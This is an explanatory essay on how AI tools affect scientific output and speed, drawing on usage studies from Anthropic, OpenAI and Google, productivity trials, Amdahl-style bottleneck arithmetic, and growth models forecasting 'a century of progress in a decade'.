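Language models also make papers easier to write. In a paper in *Science* in December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues examined about 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before journal review. They used changes in the wording of abstracts to estimate when each author started using a language model. Compared with similar authors who had not started using one, these authors then posted about a third more papers on a site for physics, mathematics and computer science, and more than 50% more on sites for biology and the social sciences. The largest gains, up to 89%, were among researchers with Asian names, many of whom probably write English as a second language.

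Kusumegi and colleagues also found that good writing had become a worse guide to quality. Papers with more complex language were more likely to get into a journal if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Editors and readers have therefore lost a quick way to sort papers. If 20 of 100 papers are useful and AI adds 50 useless ones, someone picking at random has to read 7.5 papers on average to find a useful one, instead of 5.

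Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, expected problems of this kind. In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), they argued that the number of papers has grown enormously for decades while progress, on the available measures, has stayed level or slowed. If progress is limited by how fast scientists can absorb and judge new ideas, more papers won't help. They compared publishing more papers to adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a tollbooth.

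Narayanan and Kapoor gave two reasons why AI could even make matters worse. Scientists who use AI without understanding it make mistakes, such as testing a program on the data used to train it. The pair had earlier collected about 300 papers, from 17 fields, that contained errors of this type. AI can also make good predictions from a bad theory, which removes the pressure to find a better one. Astronomers who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth could predict the planets' positions quite well by adding more circles to their model.

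Their evidence that progress has slowed is open to the same doubts as the studies of citations and research productivity. AlphaFold also weakens the point about prediction, because its predictions gave biologists like Pauli new questions to test even though it doesn't explain how a protein folds.

AI can help scientists read and check research as well as produce it. It can read papers that nobody has time for, look for errors and repeat analyses. Kusumegi and colleagues found some sign that it helps with reading, because researchers who used language models cited a wider range of work, including more books, newer papers and less-cited papers. In mathematics, a program can already check a proof that no person has read. AI could also help experimental scientists discard bad ideas before testing them, but it would need experimental results to identify them.

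## What scientists report and what usage records show

Papers and patents appear months or years after the work behind them, so they show little about the AI tools scientists use now. AI companies have more recent evidence in their products' usage records. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study that combined these records with a survey of scientists. The records show which parts of research scientists give to AI, which affects how much AI can speed up research as a whole.

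### Which work scientists give to Claude

For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), economists analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. A Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), explains the method. To protect privacy, the economists used a language model to reduce each session to labels such as "chemistry" and "data cleaning". The labels came from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks that also estimates how long researchers spend on each one. The economists could therefore compare how scientists use Claude with how they divide their research time, which excludes work such as teaching. Claude Code, in the last column, is a version of Claude that writes and runs programs.

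| Type of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

These figures are approximate. A language model helped build SciNet, so the time shares are estimates rather than measurements. On 5,000 artificial transcripts, the labeling program chose the right field 83% of the time but the right task only 69%. These errors should affect the table's broad categories less, and the main patterns barely changed when the economists kept only the sessions labeled with the most confidence.

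Gathering data takes more research time than any other task in the table but accounts for only about a ninth of the sessions, because much of that work is physical. The economists also had a language model score how well AI could in principle do each task. Scientists used Claude two to four times as much for the highest-scoring fifth of tasks as they would have if they had used it in proportion to the time each task takes. They hardly used it for the lowest-scoring fifth, which includes most physical tasks.

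They also rarely used Claude to generate ideas. Yet the 528 scientists surveyed considered this the most important activity for new discoveries, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). The number of sessions is a poor guide to influence here, since one conversation that changes a project's research question can matter more than fifty about formatting its charts.

Researchers in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2% of the Claude Code sessions. Faster work in this field could strengthen the software feedback loop.

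### How physical work limits the gain

Anthropic's economists also calculated how much more research each field could produce. They assumed that its budget stays the same and that AI takes over some of the tasks, then worked out how much research the budget would buy. They called the results scenarios, not forecasts. Radar Digital gives these figures:

| Field | Current AI, widely adopted | AI does all the non-physical work |
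|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times as much research | Up to 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | Up to 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3–4 times |

Chemistry gains least because researchers in laboratory fields spend about 40% of their time on physical work, which the scenarios leave to people. If a share s of the work can't go any faster and the rest becomes m times faster, a project takes s + (1 − s)/m of its former time. With s at 0.4, making the rest twice as fast makes the project 1.4 times as fast. Making the rest ten times as fast makes the project 2.2 times as fast, and making it a hundred times as fast raises that to 2.46. However large m becomes, the project can't go more than 1/s, or 2.5, times as fast.

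Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, and economists use a similar idea in their "weak link" models of growth. Once the other work is ten times as fast, physical work takes up 87% of the remaining time, so speeding that up would help most. Making the AI another ten times faster would raise the overall speedup only from 2.2 to 2.5 times, but robots that halved the time spent on physical work would raise it to 3.8 times.

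The three- to fourfold gains for laboratory fields exceed the limit of 2.5, probably because the scenarios hold money constant instead of time. Suppose a project needs 40 hours of laboratory work at $30 an hour and 60 hours of planning, analysis and writing at $50 an hour. The laboratory work is 40% of the time but only $1,200 of the $4,200 cost, or 29%. If AI does the rest for almost nothing, the same budget pays for 3.5 projects, provided that the laboratory spends the savings on more people to do experiments. Gains of three to four times would mean that laboratory work is between a quarter and a third of the cost. Laboratories could also exceed the limit by using AI analysis to learn more from each experiment.

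In this example the laboratory completes 3.5 times as many projects, but each one still takes at least 40% as long as before, unless the extra people can divide its experiments between them. More people can test more samples in a day, but they can't make cells grow faster. A cascade, in which each discovery has to wait for the one before, therefore speeds up by at most 2.5 times, although the laboratory can follow more cascades at once.

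The scenarios don't fully include the cost of equipment and materials. If each project in the example also used $2,000 of materials, the gain would fall from 3.5 times to 1.9 times. The scenarios also don't fully account for the quality of the hypotheses, so "more research" could include many projects that produce no useful results.

### How much time scientists think they save

OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had free access to ChatGPT through a company programme. Over half of the average scientist's messages were about reading or writing. The study also surveyed 251 of the scientists. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), they estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality. They also thought programming would take almost three times as long without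 AI, and coming up with ideas twice as long, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*.

About 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. OpenAI counted everyone who had sent at least three such messages, which a scientist can do in one afternoon, so this figure can be much higher than the 4.2% of Claude sessions without contradicting it. In about 23% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to propose research questions. More often, they asked for help with a question or idea of their own.

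About 45% of those surveyed said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited the tool's value. If AI cuts a ten-hour task to three hours but the scientist needs two more hours to check the result, the speedup drops from about 3.3 times to two times. In the messages, scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

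In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a Google study from September 2026, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly 7 hours a week on average. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure, though it sounds much smaller. Working 1.9 times as fast saves 47% of the time a task takes, so a scientist would save 7 hours by using AI for tasks that used to take about 15 hours a week. Someone who works 45 hours a week would then do what used to take 52, a gain of about 16%.

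Scientists in Google's survey reported putting most of the time they saved by using AI back into research. They also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that they spent a lot of time verifying AI output. Such a backlog is expected when experiments are the bottleneck, because AI speeds up generating hypotheses while experiments take as long as before.

### Estimated and measured savings

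All these savings are the scientists' own estimates. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts them because people judge their own productivity poorly, especially AI enthusiasts. The samples probably contain many enthusiasts. The scientists in OpenAI's study had applied for free access, and IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* reports that those in Anthropic's survey were all active AI users, mostly from the life and health sciences.

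The companies also have an interest in the results, since they sell the tools. This matters less for message counts than for the choice of survey questions and scenarios, but outsiders can't easily check the counts either. OpenAI's team classified the messages automatically, without reading them, which protected the scientists' privacy but ruled out checking the categories by hand.

In early 2025 the evaluation organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

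These programmers thought they were 1.25 times as fast when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the scientists in OpenAI's survey overestimated by the same factor, their true figure would be about 1.3 instead of 1.9. This is only an illustration, because people may judge a large gain more accurately than a small loss, and the AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker.

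METR began a second trial in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both differences could have been due to chance. The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial. METR's 2026 pilot measured a 1.8-fold difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't give the total gain, but the difference between the two models makes a large gain on computer-based tasks much easier to believe than it was in 2025.

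None of these trials covered ordinary scientific research. Anthropic has started a trial that gives social scientists access to Claude Code, but so far it has published only the preceding survey, in *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026).

### From finished tasks to discoveries

That survey covered 1,260 social scientists in early 2026 and asked what they had produced in the previous six months. A fifth of them regularly used coding agents, which write and run analyses by themselves. Compared with others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, these users had started about 10% more projects and posted about 75% more working papers, or roughly half a paper more per person. But they had not submitted more papers to journals.

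The agents were new, so the extra papers may not have reached journals yet. Agents may also help more with starting a project than with finishing it. The users may have been more productive to begin with, which is why the trial is necessary. Seventy percent of the social scientists were more optimistic about AI's effect on the number of publishable papers than about its effect on their field.

OpenAI's survey asked respondents to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Nearly all of them expected it sooner with AI, and about half expected it three to six years sooner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

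A discovery that takes four to seven years instead of ten is 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. If every part of the work went 1.9 times as fast, the discovery would take 5.3 years, near the middle of the four-to-seven-year range. So these scientists could have reached their answers by applying the time savings they already see on tasks to a whole project, without expecting discoveries to compound. The reason they gave most often was faster completion of research tasks. Their answers support the claim that AI speeds up research, though only as opinion. The question was about a single discovery, so the answers don't show whether they expected that discovery to lead to more.

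Radar Digital reports that about 40% of the scientists in Anthropic's survey thought AI would be able to carry out whole research projects independently by 2030. About 64% thought it would be able to by 2035, and 16% thought it never would.

Chris Liao, who led OpenAI's study, considers AI's effect on ideas an important open question, including how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers and what influence they have. Usage records could help answer it if scientists let researchers match their AI conversations to their later papers. Researchers could then count the work that followed from each idea and compare ideas from AI with ideas from people.

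## Forecasts of a century of progress in a decade

In OpenAI's survey, about half of the scientists expected AI to bring a ten-year discovery forward by three to six years. Some forecasters expect much faster progress, with a century's worth in ten years. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought set out a calculation behind this forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The calculation relies on a huge increase in research effort, and hardly at all on discoveries leading to one another.

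### How much more research a century would take

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. They start from the point when AI systems together contribute as much as all human researchers, which they think is likely within two decades and possible much sooner. When they wrote, in early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both gains went entirely into running more AI researchers, AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

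These trends may slow, so they also considered a conservative scenario in which developers can no longer make training runs larger, no software feedback loop starts, and AI research effort grows fivefold a year. Research effort would still increase about ten-million-fold over a decade.

To work out what this effort would achieve, they used the idea production function, with λ (crowding) at 0.75 and β (fishing out) at 2.4. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4%/2.4, or 1.25% a year, which makes it about 3.5 times as good after a century. A century of progress in a decade means getting the same improvement in ten years.

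Because of crowding, making technology improve ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much effort. The easier ideas also run out ten times as fast, so effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Together, these two factors raise the required effort about 620-fold, which is the source of the 600 figure.

That route assumes a big jump in effort at the start. If effort instead grows by the same percentage throughout, much of it arrives late in the decade, and the equation gives a required rise of about 2,700-fold. The conservative scenario also far exceeds this, and by this method it produces about 280 years of progress, close to the roughly 300 that MacAskill and Moorhouse report.

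The table repeats the calculation with more crowding (a lower λ) and more fishing out (a higher β). Every row starts with technology improving by 1.25% a year.

| λ | β | Rise in effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress in a decade from a ten-million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 2,700-fold | 280 years |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 100,000-fold | 150 years |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 140,000-fold | 160 years |
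| 0.5 | 4.8 | 34-million-fold | 90 years |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 20-billion-fold | 54 years |

The required effort changes enormously, but the forecast still holds if β doubles or λ is cut to 0.5, because ten million is so large. It fails narrowly if both change, and clearly if λ is 0.25.

The value of λ for AI researchers is very uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers comes from average ability falling as more people enter research. Copies of an AI system would all have the same ability, so λ might be closer to 1 for them. But copies may keep producing the same ideas, as the model in the Stanford study of research proposals did.

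It's also doubtful whether the equation still works at this scale. American research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, and the forecast applies exponents estimated from that period to a ten-million-fold rise. At the suggestion of the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a less favourable equation, in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Under this equation, a ten-million-fold rise in effort raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They acknowledged that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

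But growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, growth averages about 10.6% a year, or about 70 years of progress over the decade. This version also ignores fishing out, and including it with β at 2.4 reduces the total to about 35 years. The form of the equation therefore matters more than moderate changes to its parameters.

### What experiments do to the calculation

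The calculation so far counts only cognitive work. To allow for laboratory work and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse replaced research effort with C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is cognitive work and P is everything physical. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on staff. If P doesn't grow, their original route requires cognitive work to rise about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold. They allowed for 10,000-fold, which is a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

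In this formula, thinking can replace experiments without limit, so ten million times as much thinking in the same laboratories counts as 79,000 times as much research effort. Under the 1/s limit, by contrast, a project can go at most 3.3 times as fast if 30% of it is physical work that nothing can replace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect something closer to their formula. AI systems could put an immense amount of thought into choosing each experiment, get more from existing data, and use simulations where these are accurate enough. Companies would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories, staffed first by people and later by robots. A century's worth of progress is an average across fields, so it could happen even if medicine stood still, as long as mathematics and computer science moved fast enough.

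The argument from averages has a weakness, which its proponents mention in a footnote. When a product becomes very cheap, people may spend a smaller part of their income on it, so further improvements add less to the economy. Farming now produces less than 1% of American GDP, although it has become far more productive. A century of progress in mathematics might also do little for living standards if people had to build factories and run clinical trials before they could use the results.

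Despite these obstacles, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how far a very large amount of thinking can replace experiments.

### Experts in every field

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI systems with expertise in many fields could carry insights from one to another, but their calculation doesn't include this effect. The equation has a single stock of ideas, not divided by field, and its exponents come from the record of human research. If AI made links between fields much easier to find, β might be lower than 2.4, but they didn't adjust it.

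A β of 2.4 means a φ of −1.4, so a fixed number of researchers would make smaller and smaller advances as knowledge grew. Discovery doesn't sustain itself at that value, so the century of progress in the forecast comes from the amount of research alone. Insights that spread between fields would add to that progress.

### Amodei's compressed century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He imagined millions of copies of a system that was more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could direct experiments as well as analyse data.

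Amodei guesses that biology has about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Most of his examples are general tools, such as CRISPR, genome sequencing and new kinds of microscope. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also could have been made much earlier. He therefore expects that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

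If these discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues as before, biology as a whole advances 5.5 times as fast. That gives 55 years of progress in a decade, which is at the low end of his forecast. Reaching 100 years would require AI to speed up the ordinary work as well.

He acknowledges that there are limits to what intelligence can do. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data don't exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and people and laws can slow progress. He expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time. For example, clinical trials take so long partly because most drugs work only slightly, so a trial of a drug with a large effect would need fewer patients.

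The forecast also depends on how many major discoveries require earlier ones. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, are independent, so AI systems could work on them at the same time. If each discovery takes two years even with AI, a hundred independent ones could fit in a decade, but only five could if each needed the one before. Restriction enzymes, DNA sequencing and CRISPR formed such a chain. Progress in biology would therefore be harder to compress into a decade if many discoveries belonged to long chains, even though each discovery would make others possible.

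Amodei's figures are an informed guess, and his company sells AI, so it has an interest in optimistic forecasts. The early years of CRISPR research show that the famous delays in scientific discovery are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Why free software would add only 2%

Charles Jones, who built the model of ideas as recipes, expects much slower change. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the economy as a large set of tasks that must all be done, so the tasks that improve most slowly are weak links that limit growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate or which hypothesis to test.

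The model depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, an unlimited amount of one task has a limited effect. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of the economy's costs and becomes free and unlimited, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. If σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, making the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti's main estimates use a σ of 0.3, which gives a gain of less than 1%.

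They also considered making all the cognitive work in the economy free, assuming it accounts for a third of GDP. The result depends heavily on σ, which is uncertain. Output rises by about 19% if σ is 0.3 and more than triples if it is 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also reports the 19% figure, from Jones's later journal article.

These economists disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly about how much thinking can achieve by itself, since both pairs make similar assumptions about fishing out. Suppose again that research is 70% cognitive and 30% physical. In the same formula, with σ at 0.3, unlimited thinking multiplies research effort by less than 1.7. MacAskill and Moorhouse in effect set σ to 1, so a ten-million-fold increase in thinking multiplies research effort by 79,000.

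### Growth to 2040

Free software is a one-off change. Over time, machines also take over more tasks, including research tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation produces more ideas, which improve the machines, which then take over further tasks. They worked out two paths for growth in income per person:

| How fast machines improve | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|
| As in American business since 1950 | Barely above 2% a year in 2040, and 2.5% by 2075 |
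| As in the computer industry | More than 6% a year by 2030, and nearly 10% by 2040 |

Growth of 2% a year makes people about seven times as rich after a century. Achieving that in a decade takes growth of about 22% a year, which neither path reaches by 2040. But in the equations, income on the faster path becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a later version, from Jones's May 2026 slides, growth on the faster path rises to 13%.

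The two paths differ in how strongly the loop from ideas to automation to more ideas feeds itself. The number that measures this plays much the same role as the multiplication factor, k, and growth explodes if it is above 1. Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.95 for the slower path and 2.06 for the faster one. At 0.95, income growth eventually settles at 19% a year if the population keeps growing by 1% a year, but growth is still only 2.5% in 2075. Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk on the model, *Past Automation and Future AI*, gives the delay before any explosion as about 75 years.

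The historical evidence behind these paths is weaker than the precise figures make it look. No official records show which tasks machines took over and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated. They call this measurement "heroic". From it they calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

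### Will the last tasks take decades?

Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but expect AI to remove them sooner. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as caring for a confused patient overnight or rewiring an old building. The blogger Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. The economy would then grow by at least 30% a year by 2040, limited perhaps by energy but not by a shortage of human workers.

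He argues that AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early (between 2017 and 2023) to show the effect. His main evidence is how quickly AI has caught up with people on computer-based tasks. This is good evidence about cognitive work, but he extends the trend to physical work, where his forecast also requires companies to design and build enormous numbers of robots. As a reason for caution, Jones points out in his slides that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after they completed a desert race in 2005.

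In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to the model's structure. In the model, ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that mainly improve AI. And it assumes that a machine either replaces a worker on a task or doesn't help with it, whereas an AI assistant might help an electrician finish sooner.

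These objections suggest that the slower path is too slow, though Coey doesn't calculate by how much. The next few years should help settle the argument, because the two paths differ by about four percentage points of annual growth by 2030.

### When the faster field is AI research

Progress in most fields doesn't create more researchers. A better photocopier helps the engineers who design the next one, but only slightly, so the effect soon dies out. MacAskill and Moorhouse contrast this example with the software feedback loop, which speeds up AI research, a field where a better product can itself do more research.

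The loop speeds up if λ is greater than β for AI software. The estimates that suggest λ is greater are based on human programmers, in periods when computing power was growing too. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even. In August 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, also at Forethought, gave about a 60% chance that, once AI could do all the work of AI researchers, more than three years of AI progress would take less than one year. They gave about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

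AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and a shortage of it could limit the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in 2025 using data from leading AI companies. One version of their analysis implied that more research labour could easily make up for scarce computing power. Another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the newest models, implied that it could hardly do so at all. The data were too limited to show which version was right.

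Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that each trip round the loop takes time, because somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can start improving the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and proves that progress can become infinite by a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

He describes a simple model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. If a doubling can never take less than three months, the first four still take 3.75 years, and after that there are four a year. Speed then rises 16-fold a year but never becomes infinite.

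Progress can keep accelerating even with a fixed generation time if each generation improves on the last by a larger factor. Ord therefore thinks a strong feedback loop normally produces very fast growth that stays finite. The equations in which growth becomes infinite at some date, including the usual economic ones, leave out the generation time.

AI systems can't yet do all of this research. In Epoch AI's 2026 test, they failed to match a recent training method developed by humans. If they could do all of it, the loop would give other sciences far more research effort but wouldn't remove their bottlenecks. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, which includes the loop, AI research effort rises 100-trillion-fold in a decade. That is ten million times the increase in the conservative scenario, but fishing out and crowding offset most of the extra effort, so the method used in the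 table gives about 660 years of progress instead of 280.

### How earlier forecasts have done

None of the forecasts of a century of progress in a decade has come due, but other predictions about AI can now be checked, and forecasters recently underestimated it in mathematics. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of 2026. Terence Tao had guessed that an AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, might come in 2050, and prediction markets also gave it low odds. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis appeared in November 2026.

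One surprise is some evidence against a forecaster, but it doesn't show that the forecaster is bad, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. If you trusted two groups equally, and one gave an event a 10% chance while the other gave it 50%, then after the event happened you should trust the second group's view five times as much as the first's.

The superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also collected the 10% forecast, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Two underestimates are harder to attribute to chance than one, although both concern mathematics.

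Over a longer period, many predictions were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016 and that they earn more.

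Hinton's mistake is probably a better guide to laboratory science than Tao's, because analysing data and forming hypotheses are likewise only part of a laboratory scientist's work. *Understanding AI* also suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not carry over well to tasks outside mathematics and programming.

The mistaken forecasts about mathematics are a reason to expect AI to take over the cognitive parts of research in other sciences, such as analysing data and designing experiments, earlier than most experts predict. They are also a reason to distrust any forecast that depends on AI being unable to do a particular kind of thinking for decades. But they provide almost no evidence about the physical parts of research. If physical work takes up 40% of a project's time and doesn't speed up, the project can go at most 2.5 times as fast, so a century of such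 projects would still take at least 40 years.
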